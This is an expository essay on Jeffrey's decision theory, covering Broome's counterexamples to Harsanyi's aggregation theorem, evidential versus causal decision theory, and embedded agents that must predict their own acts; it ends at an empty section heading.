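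However, desirability is value divided by probability, and social probability is much less constrained. Broome proves that society must agree with its members about the probability of anything that is neutral for all of them. For other propositions, the social probability need not match anyone's. He also states that social desirability can be a sum of individual desirabilities exactly when permitted changes can make society's probability function and those of all its members identical.

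### A society that does not add utilities

Broome's first counterexample involves two people and the four quarters of an interval, which we can think of as four wind directions. Ada and Ben both consider the four equally likely. Ada likes south and west winds, and Ben likes south and east winds:

| Wind | P, Ada and Ben | D, Ada | D, Ben | P, society | v, society | D, society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
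| North | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1 |
| East | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| West | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

If v₁ and v₂ are Ada's and Ben's value measures and λ is the probability function they share, the social measures are

v = (v₁ + v₂)/2 and P = λ + (v₁ − v₂)/4.

Suppose a proposition has desirability x for Ada and y for Ben. Its social desirability is v divided by P, which equals 2(x + y)/(4 + x − y). Since x and y lie between −1 and 1, this value rises whenever one of them rises and the other stays the same, so the social ranking respects unanimity.

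But no permitted change of scale turns the social desirabilities into a sum. Each person and society could have new desirabilities of the form aD/(1 + cD), with their own a and c. East and west winds are worth 0 to society, so Ada's and Ben's new numbers would have to cancel out for both:

a₁/(1 − c₁) = a₂/(1 + c₂) and a₁/(1 + c₁) = a₂/(1 − c₂).

These equations imply that a₁ = a₂ and c₂ = −c₁. The new sums for north and south winds are then equal and opposite, so society's own c must be 0, and a south wind is worth 2a₁/(1 − c₁²) to society. Now consider "north or east", which is worth −1 to Ada, 0 to Ben and −2/3 to society. The sum is right only if

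(2/3) × 2a₁/(1 − c₁²) = a₁/(1 − c₁),

which makes c₁ equal to 1/3. But "south or west" is worth 1 to Ada, 0 to Ben and 2/5 to society, and the same calculation makes c₁ equal to 1/5.

A different society could add Ada's and Ben's utilities. If we keep the social value measure and use the shared probability of 1/4 for each wind, social desirability becomes the average of Ada's and Ben's desirabilities. Coherence and unanimity therefore allow society to add utilities in this case, but don't require it.

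### The two assumptions the full theorem needs

Broome recovers Harsanyi's conclusion by also assuming that everyone's preferences are unbounded and that, for any person and any proposition, there is a proposition exactly as good or bad for her that is neutral for everyone else. The second assumption is a strong form of independence between people.

Together these force all the probabilities to agree. If society respects unanimity, any two of the probability functions differ only by a weighted sum of people's value measures, as society's differs from λ by (v₁ − v₂)/4 in the example. Suppose Ben's probability function differs from Ada's by a sum that includes bv₁. Then, for a proposition that matters only to Ada, his probability is hers multiplied by 1 + bD₁. Ada's preferences are unbounded, so b must be 0, just as c had to be 0 for a single agent with unbounded preferences.

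Broome finds the independence assumption implausible. Nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, and the assumption requires something just as bad for one person that everyone else views calmly. He finds unboundedness harder to judge, but thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were unbounded.

Neither assumption is enough alone. The wind example satisfies independence, but its preferences are bounded. In Broome's second counterexample, two people have unbounded preferences and different probabilities, and the social P and v are plain averages of theirs. The two people always agree on whether a proposition is above or below desirability 1. If it is x above 1 for one person and y above 1 for the other, it is 2xy/(x + y) above 1 for society, so the social preference again respects unanimity. No social preference could be a sum here, because the two people's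 probabilities differ and no permitted transformation can change them.

The assumptions are not necessary either, since people might happen to agree about probabilities. Broome doubts that any weaker conditions would be simple and general enough to be interesting. He is more confident in a version of the theorem about what is good for people instead of what they prefer. He argues that judgements about how good an uncertain prospect is for someone presuppose probabilities that are the same for everyone, so this version needs only the mild assumption we started with.

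### Gambles on the wind

Broome had expected the extra freedom in Jeffrey's theory to help, since it offers more utility functions to build a sum from. He suggests that the theorem works elsewhere because other theories have people rank arbitrary gambles, including causally impossible ones, and so determine utilities tightly. Society may have to add utilities only because we insist that it be coherent and respect unanimity about things that could not happen.

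The wind example supports this. If a fair coin determined the wind, with heads bringing "north or east" and tails "south or west", the gamble would be worth 0 to both Ada and Ben, so they would be indifferent between it and T. Its expected desirability for society would be (−2/3 + 2/5)/2 = −2/15, so society would rank it below T and violate unanimity. In Jeffrey's theory, the two prospects can be combined only by joining them with "or". That gives T, in which their social probabilities are 3/8 and 5/8, and the weighted average of their desirabilities is 0, as it should be.

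A very general version of Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the matter, because it does not apply to the wind example. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2019) allows gaps in preferences and infinitely many people, but it requires the combinations of values that prospects can have for the individuals and society to form a convex set, so that there is always a prospect halfway between any two. The desirabilities in the wind example fail this condition, since no proposition is worth 0 to Ada, 0 to Ben and −2/15 to society.

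Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, takes a more favourable view. He lists Broome's proof among several versions of the theorem and finds the robustness of Harsanyi's conclusion remarkable. But the versions based on the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage use arbitrary gambles, and Bradley's own argument assumes that society ranks every possible distribution of well-being across people and states. If Broome's suspicion is right, the agreement between these versions is weaker evidence than it seems. Bradley could answer with his theory of conditionals, in which Ada and Ben can rank "if heads, north or east; if tails, south or west" without believing that coins control the wind. The wind society would then have to rank this option too, and could no longer satisfy all the conditions.

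### Combining beliefs and desires separately

One could also reject the requirement to respect unanimity, because people sometimes agree for opposite reasons. *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi* gives an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which two experts compare two options:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, Alice | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Option 1, Alice | 1 | 0.5 |
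| Option 2, Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Probability, Bob | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Option 1, Bob | 0.5 | 1 |
| Option 2, Bob | 1 | 0 |

Both experts value option 1 at 0.6 and option 2 at 0.8. If we average their probabilities and utilities separately, each state has probability 0.5, making option 1 worth 0.75 and option 2 only 0.5. Raiffa thought that someone advised by such experts should be willing to overrule their shared preference for option 2. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) propose a milder remedy, which requires society to respect unanimity only about acts that depend on events whose probabilities people nearly agree on. Society's utility is then still a sum of individual utilities, but its beliefs can be anything.

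Economists describe the separate averaging of beliefs and utilities as "ex post" aggregation. It requires outcomes whose utility does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and in an atomless algebra there are none. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, showed that the group's preference can then depend on how finely it describes its options. In their later example, two diners have to decide together whether to order an unspecified dessert. The probabilities below are conditional on ordering it:

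| Dessert | P, Alice | D, Alice | P, Bob | D, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | 1/8 | 68 | 1/2 | −136 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 1/8 | −100 | 1/4 | 320 |
| Pie | 3/4 | 16 | 1/4 | −32 |

Dessert is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and no dessert is worth 0 to both. Suppose they average their probabilities and add their desirabilities. If they treat dessert as a single prospect, it is worth 12 to the group. Now suppose they distinguish ice cream, which is worth −16 to Alice and 16 to Bob, from pie, which is worth 16 to Alice and −32 to Bob. Ice cream is then worth 0 to the group and pie −16. Each has an average probability of 1/2, so dessert is worth −8 and they should refuse it. If they also distinguish the two flavours, dessert is worth 12 again. Suitably chosen further subdivisions can keep reversing the group's preference endlessly, even though Alice and Bob each prefer dessert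 throughout.

The group could avoid this by adding only the utilities of complete possible worlds, but according to *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, that is beyond human ability. Hild (2017) proves in *The Instability of Ex Post and Robust Aggregation without State-Consequence Separation* that this kind of instability does not depend on Savage's division between states and consequences.

### Adding the arrows

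Demski, who pictures each proposition as an arrow with coordinates P and v, suggests that agents who merge their preferences should add their arrows. For two agents with equal weight, the group's desirability for A is then

[P₁(A)D₁(A) + P₂(A)D₂(A)] / [P₁(A) + P₂(A)].

Demski believes this works but says he has not worked it out in detail. It does prevent the flipping. If Alice and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that they will have dessert, the formula gives dessert a value of 6 however finely they describe it, because the sum of two additive measures is additive.

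The suggestion to add arrows was partly a response to work by Critch, which implies that when agents with different beliefs merge, their relative influence has to change as evidence comes in. Adding arrows does this automatically. If Alice gave the evidence a probability of 0.8 and Bob gave it 0.2, her part of the sum counts four times as much as his afterwards.

Broome's results support half of the proposal. Given his mild assumption, any coherent group that respects unanimity must have a value measure that is a weighted sum of its members' measures. But adding the probabilities as well does not guarantee that the group respects unanimity. Suppose that Ada and Ben have these attitudes to four incompatible propositions:

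| Proposition | P, Ada | D, Ada | P, Ben | D, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Z | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ada and Ben both prefer "W or Y" to "X or Y". Ada does because Y is good for her and W dilutes it less than X does, and Ben does because Y is bad for him and W dilutes it more. When we add their arrows, "W or Y" has desirability 0.18/1.1, or about 0.16, and "X or Y" has 0.18/0.9, or 0.2, so the group prefers "X or Y".

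The problem arises because they disagree about W and X, which are neutral for both of them. Giving Ada more weight would fix this case. But if each person also has something that matters only to them, Broome's theorem about neutral propositions implies that no coherent group preference can respect unanimity when they disagree in this way, whatever the weights.

Demski had in mind agents choosing a joint policy, which is less demanding than ranking every proposition. If the agents agree on the probability of each available policy, the formula ranks the policies by average desirability, so the group never chooses a policy when everyone prefers another.

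In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) studies groups that must satisfy expected utility theory and update their preferences by Bayes' rule, as their members do. Under mild further conditions, such groups must combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically, by multiplying powers of the members' probabilities and rescaling the result. A group that adds arrows combines beliefs linearly. After new evidence, it therefore cannot recalculate its preferences from its members' updated probabilities using the old weights. It also needs a record of how well each member predicted the evidence.

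The result of adding arrows also depends on c. If we set c to 1/2 for Ada and −1/2 for Ben in the wind example, their probabilities for north, east, south and west become

- 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8 for Ada;
- 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8 for Ben.

The averages are 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which are the social probabilities in Broome's counterexample. If we set c to 0 for both people and add their arrows, we get the society that averages their utilities. That society is indifferent between "north or east" and "north or west", while the society in the counterexample prefers "north or west". Ada's and Ben's preferences are the same in both cases.

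So the choice of c can change what a group should prefer. Someone who thinks there is no fact about c could treat it like the unit of utility and let Ada and Ben settle it when they decide how much each of them counts. Ada and Ben would then be negotiating over what probability to give a west wind, even though both would say it is as likely as any other wind.

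## Whether acts can be treated as ordinary propositions

Ada and Ben can learn that a west wind is blowing, but they cannot make it blow. Jeffrey's algebra also contains propositions that an agent can make true, such as "I smoke". He evaluates these with the same formula as propositions about the wind, using probabilities given that they are true. An agent can therefore consider possibilities whose probabilities depend on what she does, which Savage's theory does not allow. Critics object that a good result can be more probable given an act even if the act does not help to bring it about.

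### States that depend on the act

Act–state independence is the assumption that the probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. Savage's formula needs this assumption because it gives each state the same probability whatever the act. To see what goes wrong without it, suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and the states are a long life and a short one. A long life is worth 10 to her either way, since the pleasures and drawbacks of smoking would then cancel out. A short life is worth 1 if she smokes and 0 if she quits. She thinks she has a 50% chance of a long life if she smokes and an 80% chance if she quits.

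Smoking is as good as quitting if she has a long life and better if she has a short one. If we used the same probability of a long life for both acts, smoking would therefore be worth more, unless a long life were certain. Jeffrey's formula instead uses the probability of a long life given each act, which is 0.5 for smoking and 0.8 for quitting. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and quitting 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she prefers to quit.

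Savage's sure-thing principle also fails here. Smoking and quitting have the same outcome if she lives a long life, so according to the principle, changing that outcome for both acts should not affect her preference between them. But suppose her pension fund collapses, so that a long life would be spent in poverty and be worth −10. Smoking is now worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5 and quitting 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8. She now prefers to smoke, because she wants to avoid a long life. Her preferences before and after the collapse both make sense, but together they violate the principle.

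The principle assumes that a shared outcome cancels out when we compare two acts. If the probability of a long life were p on both acts, it would contribute 10p to each, or −10p without the pension, and the comparison would depend only on what happens in a short life. In the smoker's case, a long life contributes 5 to one act and 8 to the other, so it does not cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Bolker's axioms have no such restriction. Averaging compares a proposition with the different ways it could be true, so it applies to "I smoke" whatever smoking does to her lifespan.

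### Finding independent states

Savage's remedy is to use the smoker's constitution as the state instead of her lifespan. Suppose there are three possibilities:

| Constitution | Probability | Smoke | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (long life either way) | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive (long life only if she quits) | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Frail (short life either way) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Smoking is worth 5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 5.5 and quitting 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, as before. A change in her preference also no longer conflicts with the sure-thing principle, because losing the pension makes quitting worse in the sensitive case, where the two acts have different outcomes.

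However, we need to know something about her beliefs to choose these states. Constitution is suitable because she thinks whether she smokes is no sign of her constitution, while lifespan is unsuitable because she thinks smoking affects how long she will live. Someone else might think that people with sensitive lungs seldom take up smoking. For that person, the probabilities of the three constitutions would depend on the act, and we would have to look for different states.

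Savage wanted to work out an agent's beliefs from her preferences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his axioms are plausible only if we describe the acts using states that the agent already considers independent of them. We must therefore know part of what she believes before we can use her preferences to measure the rest. Jeffrey's formula is partition invariant, so it does not depend on the choice of states.

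### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a long life given that she smokes, regardless of why that probability is low. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene made people both inclined to smoke and likely to die young. A smoker could then have the same conditional probabilities as before, 0.5 and 0.8. The formula would again favour quitting by 8 to 5.5, although quitting would not lengthen her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites similar medical cases, in which an attractive behaviour is a symptom of a condition rather than a cause of it.

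Broome presents the problem with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Cora and her twin Dora must each act nice or nasty, without any contact. Each cares only about her own payoff, and these are Cora's:

| | Dora nice | Dora nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Cora nice | 5 | 0 |
| Cora nasty | 7 | 1 |

The twins think very much alike. Suppose Cora thinks that, whichever act she chooses, there is a 90% chance that Dora will choose the same one. By Jeffrey's formula, acting nice is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But if Dora is nice, Cora gets 2 more by being nasty, and if Dora is nasty, Cora gets 1 more. Since Cora cannot influence Dora, most people conclude that she should act nasty. Broome argues that using the theory as a guide to action confuses evidence with cause, because Cora's acting nice is a sign that Dora will be nice but does not make her nice.

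Broome argues that such situations are common. A worker deciding whether to join a union may think that others like him will decide as he does, although his joining would not cause them to join. A government may want to expand the money supply. Expansion raises employment if the public does not expect it, but only causes inflation if the public does. If people are good at predicting policy, an expansion is evidence that they expected one. By Jeffrey's formula, the government should therefore leave the money supply alone. Yet many economists think that once expectations have formed, the government does better to expand, whatever the public expects.

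The government's dilemma has the same form as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces this problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

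Lewis also shows that the correlation can be very weak. With these sums, and if value is proportional to money, Jeffrey's formula favours leaving the $1,000 whenever the agent thinks the prediction is more than 50.05% reliable on average. Cora's payoffs require a stronger correlation. If m is the chance that Dora acts as Cora does, acting nice is worth 5m and acting nasty is worth 7 − 6m, so the formula favours acting nice when m is more than 7/11, or about 64%. Many people have to deal with someone who is at least that likely to act as they do.

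### The causal formula

In 1981 Lewis accused Jeffrey's theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". His alternative takes the states to be hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. If K₁, …, Kₙ are these hypotheses, the causal utility of an act A is

U(A) = P(K₁)D(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ)D(A and Kₙ).

The smoker's three constitutions are hypotheses of this kind. Cora has only two such hypotheses, that Dora will be nice and that she will be nasty. If q is the probability that Dora will be nice, acting nice is worth 5q and acting nasty is worth 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q, so acting nasty is better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

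Like Savage, Lewis uses the same probabilities for the states whichever act he is evaluating. But he does not require the agent to consider the states probabilistically independent of her acts. Cora thinks her act is strong evidence about Dora's. The causal formula leaves out this evidence because Cora's act has no effect on Dora's.

### Evidential replies

Some philosophers accept what Jeffrey's formula implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden among those who defend taking only the opaque box. Their main reason is that people who take only that box usually end up richer. Similarly, if many pairs of twins like Cora and Dora played the game, those who acted nice would average 4.5 and those who acted nasty would average 1.6.

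Causal decision theorists answer that the game rewards irrational people. Someone who acts nasty and gets 1 would probably have got 0 by acting nice, and someone who acts nice and gets 5 could have had 7 by acting nasty. Both sides can accept these numbers. They disagree about whether Cora should compare herself with people who choose differently or with how she would have done if she had chosen differently.

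Other evidentialists try to show that Jeffrey's formula does not recommend acting nice. Ellery Eells argued that the twins' choices match because the same beliefs and desires produce both. Once Cora has examined her own beliefs and desires, he argued, her choice gives her no further evidence about what Dora will do. If she then thinks Dora is 50% likely to be nice whichever act she considers, Jeffrey's formula gives 2.5 for acting nice and 4 for acting nasty, in agreement with the causal formula.

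This defence requires Cora to know herself well. Lewis and others objected that a theory of choice should also give good advice to people who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 2023 analysis by Simon Huttegger, adds that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how she decides.

### Jeffrey's amendments

Jeffrey wanted to avoid the result without bringing causation into the theory. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* he distinguished deciding to do something from doing it, and recommended "ratifiable" choices. A choice is ratifiable if the agent would still consider the act best once she had decided on it.

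Suppose Cora has decided to act nice. She is then 90% confident that Dora will act nice, and she does not think that acting against her decision would change this. Acting nice is worth 4.5, but acting nasty would be worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so the decision is not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to act nasty, she is only 10% confident that Dora will act nice. Acting nasty is then worth 1.6 and acting nice would be worth 0.5, so she would stand by her decision.

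Bas van Fraassen found a counterexample to this reasoning. Suppose people sometimes fail to carry out their decisions, and that the twins' slips are correlated, as their decisions are. Cora has decided to act nasty, but she thinks that if she slips and acts nice, there is a 90% chance that Dora will slip too. Acting nice would be worth 4.5, and acting nasty still only 1.6. Deciding to act nasty is therefore no longer ratifiable, although Cora still has no influence on Dora.

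In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), Armendt uses the same case against Eells. However well Cora knows her beliefs and desires, she cannot tell from them whether she is about to slip, so her act is still evidence about Dora's. Eells and Elliott Sober replied that standards of rational choice do not properly apply to the problem faced by an agent with such slips. Armendt thinks this would be true if Cora's act were bound to match Dora's whatever she decided. But if slips are only occasional, her decision still largely determines what she does, and she can reasonably ask what to decide.

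Jeffrey later doubted this solution and argued that Newcomb problems are not really decisions. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, finds his doubts about the solution unconvincing, but argues that ratifiability gives valid results only if we tacitly assume causal decision theory. The calculation without slips supports this, because we compared acting nice with acting nasty while holding the probability of Dora's act fixed, as the causal formula does. Joyce also thinks that Newcomb problems are decisions, because an agent can regard her decision as the cause of her act, however closely her acts have been correlated with the states until now.

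### Valuation without decision

Broome accepts that Cora should act nasty, but he denies that this refutes Jeffrey's account of desirability. If she learned that she was going to act nice, she would be right to be pleased, because Dora would probably be nice too. In a natural sense, it would be better for her if she acted nice. Jeffrey's formula measures how good a proposition would be in this sense, which Broome thinks causal decision theory cannot express.

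He admits that valuations matter because they ultimately give us reasons for decisions. But the connection can be indirect. A government comparing policies may need to know how good various developments would be for its citizens, whether or not the citizens could choose them. Broome has this use in mind when he asks whether a society that respects unanimity must add utilities. Cora and Dora both find "Cora acts nice" better than "Cora acts nasty", in the sense of valuation, and it seems right that society should agree.

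The unanimity condition is hard to apply to preferences that guide decisions. To use Savage's theory, we could treat Dora's acts as the states for Cora and Cora's acts as the states for Dora, but then the twins would not be ranking the same options. If we choose states that suit both twins, the options have to be joint acts, such as "both act nice", and the rankings no longer show Cora's preference for acting nasty.

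Armendt gives a more formal reason to separate the two kinds of preference by showing that an agent who ranks acts by their causal utility violates Impartiality. He adds to Newcomb's problem a small chance that the agent will receive some money from an unrelated source. Suppose the predictor has forecast that she will take one box. She may then be indifferent between taking both boxes without the extra money and taking one box with it. If we join each of these to a third proposition, whether she is still indifferent can depend on which proposition we choose, and Impartiality forbids this. Her preferences about what news to receive do not violate the axiom, and Armendt thinks that Jeffrey's theory describes them correctly.

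Broome's reading therefore keeps Bolker's theorem as an account of how good things would be, but gives up Jeffrey's hope that an agent could use the same numbers to decide what to do. Someone who accepts this reading still needs a rule for choosing between acts.

### Probability under a supposition

Joyce claims that causal decision theorists, like evidential ones, need Jeffrey's framework, because both evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it. They disagree only about what kind of supposition this should be.

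He writes P(X ‖ A) for the probability of X on the supposition that A is true. He requires that, for any given A, these numbers obey the laws of probability, P(A ‖ A) be 1, and P(X ‖ A) be at least P(A and X). An act's value is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by these probabilities. The agent should choose the act that is most valuable on the supposition that she performs it.

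One way to suppose A is to take it as news. P(X ‖ A) is then the ordinary conditional probability P(X | A), and the rule is Jeffrey's. Another way is to ask what would happen if A were true. Joyce does this with imaging, a method Lewis introduced, which moves the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar worlds where A is true.

Suppose Cora thinks it 50% likely that she will act nice. The probability is then 0.45 that both twins will be nice, 0.45 that both will be nasty, and 0.05 for each mixed case. If she conditions on her acting nice, the probability that Dora is nice is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Imaging instead makes Cora nice in every world and leaves Dora's act unchanged. The 0.05 for "Cora nasty, Dora nice" moves to "both nice", which now has probability 0.5, and the 0.45 for "both nasty" moves to "Cora nice, Dora nasty". Conditioning makes acting nice worth 4.5 and acting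 nasty 1.6, while imaging makes them worth 2.5 and 4. Both methods satisfy Joyce's three conditions.

In his 1999 book, Joyce proved a representation theorem for preferences and beliefs under a supposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how we interpret the probabilities. The framework alone therefore doesn't determine which rule to follow. There may also be more than two options, because Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, notes that different kinds of supposition produce different versions of causal decision theory, including one based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for representing interventions.

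Joyce's approach also removes a weakness in Lewis's formula, which works only if we choose the right states. Suppose we divide the possibilities by whether Dora does the same as Cora. The probability that she does is 0.9, and using it for both acts gives 4.5 for acting nice and 1.6 for acting nasty. These are the evidential answers, even though we used the causal formula, because whether the twins match depends partly on what Cora does. Lewis avoids the problem by allowing only his causal hypotheses as states. With imaging, we can keep the division into "match" and "no match". On the supposition that Cora acts nice, the probability of a match is 0.5, since Dora is 50% likely to be nice, and the answers are 2.5 and 4 again. Causal utility is then partition invariant, like desirability in Jeffrey's theory.

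Armendt's violation of Impartiality is compatible with this. Joyce requires an agent's preferences under any single supposition to have the structure that Bolker's axioms describe. But an agent choosing between two acts evaluates each under a different supposition, and a ranking that combines the results need not have that structure.

The causal version uses imaging, which also requires us to know which worlds count as most similar, and so whether Dora would have acted differently if Cora had. Jeffrey hoped to explain such causal beliefs in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. Joyce thinks this is impossible, but he gives no argument for that claim in that paper.

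### Why a causal theorist needs to know the probabilities

Evidential decision theorists can rank acts without settling which of the many pairs of P and D describes the agent, because every permitted change of pair preserves the order of all desirabilities, including those of acts. The same changes can alter the ranking given by the causal formula.

Suppose an agent can choose act a or act b, neither of which has any effect on whether state s or state t obtains. Act a is worth 1 in s and −0.9 in t, and act b is worth −0.05 in both. All four combinations are equally probable, so the average over all of them is 0, as it should be. The table shows these numbers, and those we get by setting c to 0.5:

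| Act and state | P, c = 0 | D, c = 0 | P, c = 0.5 | D, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, s | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| a, t | 0.25 | −0.9 | 0.138 | −1.636 |
| b, s | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.244 | −0.051 |
| b, t | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.244 | −0.051 |

On the original numbers, the acts are independent of the states, and both formulas give 0.05 for a and −0.05 for b. With c at 0.5, Jeffrey's formula gives about 0.049 for a and −0.051 for b, so a is still better. But the probability of s is now 0.375 + 0.244, or about 0.619, and that of t is about 0.381. The causal utility of a is therefore

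0.619 × 0.667 − 0.381 × 1.636 ≈ −0.21,

while that of b is about −0.05. The causal formula now recommends b.

The two formulas differ because choosing a has become evidence for s. The probability of s is 0.73 given a and 0.5 given b. Jeffrey's formula uses the 0.73 to evaluate a, which makes up for the larger loss in t. The causal formula uses the unconditional probability of s, 0.619, for both acts, so the loss has more weight. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* explains that the freedom in Jeffrey's theory does not carry over to causal theory because, in causal theory, the probability of one act together with a state also affects the value of the other acts. In the example, the probability of s includes the 0.244 from "b, s", which Jeffrey's formula does not use to evaluate a.

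The causal recommendation changes when c is about 0.22, well inside the permitted range from −1 to 1.11. So the agent's ranking of propositions as news does not determine what causal decision theory advises her to do. It does not even determine whether she considers the states independent of her acts, which Savage needed to know at the start.

One of Joyce's comparative beliefs would fix c. The probability of s is 0.5 + 0.2375c, so if the agent thinks s and t equally likely, c is 0 and she should choose a. Unbounded preferences would also fix c. If we know that she follows the causal formula, her choice narrows the range of c, since she will choose a only if c is below about 0.22.

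This makes it hard to combine causal decision theory with the view that there is no fact about c. Anyone who accepts both must say that there is sometimes no fact about which act an agent should choose, even if she has a complete ranking of propositions and knows exactly what her acts can influence. Evidential decision theorists can deny that there is a fact about c without this consequence, because their theory recommends act a whatever c is.

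## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether an agent's choice should be guided by what her acts are evidence for. For some agents, many of their acts are evidence about the world around them. One example is a robot that runs on a battery and shares its program with other robots. If it decides to plan its route carefully, the planning drains the battery. If it turns left at a junction, the other robots will probably turn left there too, and an engineer who has read the program may already know which way it will turn. Savage's theory requires us to sort all this into acts and states, and it is hard to say where the robot's calculations belong. AI alignment researchers call such agents "embedded", and some researchers favour Jeffrey's theory because it doesn't need this division.

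### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein 2025) starts from the idea that an agent is a physical system under the same laws as everything else, and draws two requirements from it. Richness requires a model of an agent to contain every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires the model to contain nothing she considers impossible.

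Savage's theory fails the test of richness because it gives probabilities only to sets of states, and "I take the left path" is not a set of states. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that propositions about outcomes can lack probabilities for the same reason. If whether you eat dinner tomorrow depends on your choices, some state is compatible with both your eating and your not eating. "I will eat dinner tomorrow" then doesn't correspond to any set of states, so Savage's theory gives it no probability, even if you are confident that you will eat.

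The theory fails the test of austerity because its agents have to rank impossible acts. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an act that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

In Jeffrey's theory, "I will pick up the pen", "it rains" and "tomorrow I will be 70% confident of rain" all belong to the same algebra. The algebra need not contain an act that makes wars depend on the weather. Bolker's axioms also exclude any proposition with probability zero. Austerity requires this exclusion, though it looked like a technical nuisance earlier.

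This shows that the framework can accommodate everything an agent believes, but not that it describes her accurately. As Elliott notes, the theorem applies to any suitable algebra, including one that omits some of her beliefs or contains propositions she has never considered. An atomless algebra contains endlessly fine distinctions, and a robot with finite memory could not entertain them all. Herrmann and colleagues say that atomlessness suits their view of agents but leave the explanation for later work.

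### Betting on one's own acts

Richness implies that an agent has probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she should have any. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. A weaker version of this thesis is only that an agent who is still deliberating cannot be certain which option she will choose.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for the strong version by considering bets. Suppose someone can take either $10 or $5 and prefers the $10. We offer her a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $10. If the ticket costs 90 cents, she can now end up with

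- $10.10, by buying the ticket and taking the $10;
- $10, by taking the $10 without it;
- $5, by taking the $5 without it;
- $4.10, by buying the ticket and taking the $5.

She should buy the ticket and take the $10. The same reasoning works at any price below $1, and at $1 she loses nothing by buying. If her probability for an act is the highest rate at which she would bet on it, she is certain that she will take the $10. By the weak thesis, taking the $5 is then not an option for her. In every decision, an agent would be certain that she will choose one of her best options, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not have such probabilities.

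In Spohn's version, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, an agent has no single betting rate for her own acts. Suppose act B is better for her than act A by 4. She should buy a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A, because the gain of 5 exceeds the 4 she loses by not doing B. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 if she does A has the same ratio of price to prize, but she should refuse it because the gain is only 2. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain, not on the ratio that is supposed to measure her probability.

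The ban on act probabilities also covers anything that depends on the act. The smoker in the last section thought she had a 50% chance of a long life if she smoked and an 80% chance if she quit. If she also puts her overall chance of a long life at 74%, she must think it 20% likely that she will smoke. So if she cannot have a probability for smoking, she cannot have one for a long life either. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to both propositions, so Levi rejects it as a logic of decision.

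Rabinowicz suggests a compromise. To find the desirability of smoking, the smoker needs only the probabilities of a long and a short life given that she smokes. She could have these without having a probability for smoking itself. But Bolker's theorem derives probabilities for every proposition from a complete preference ranking, so to allow propositions without probabilities, we would have to weaken its conditions considerably and give up richness.

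### Replies to Spohn and Levi

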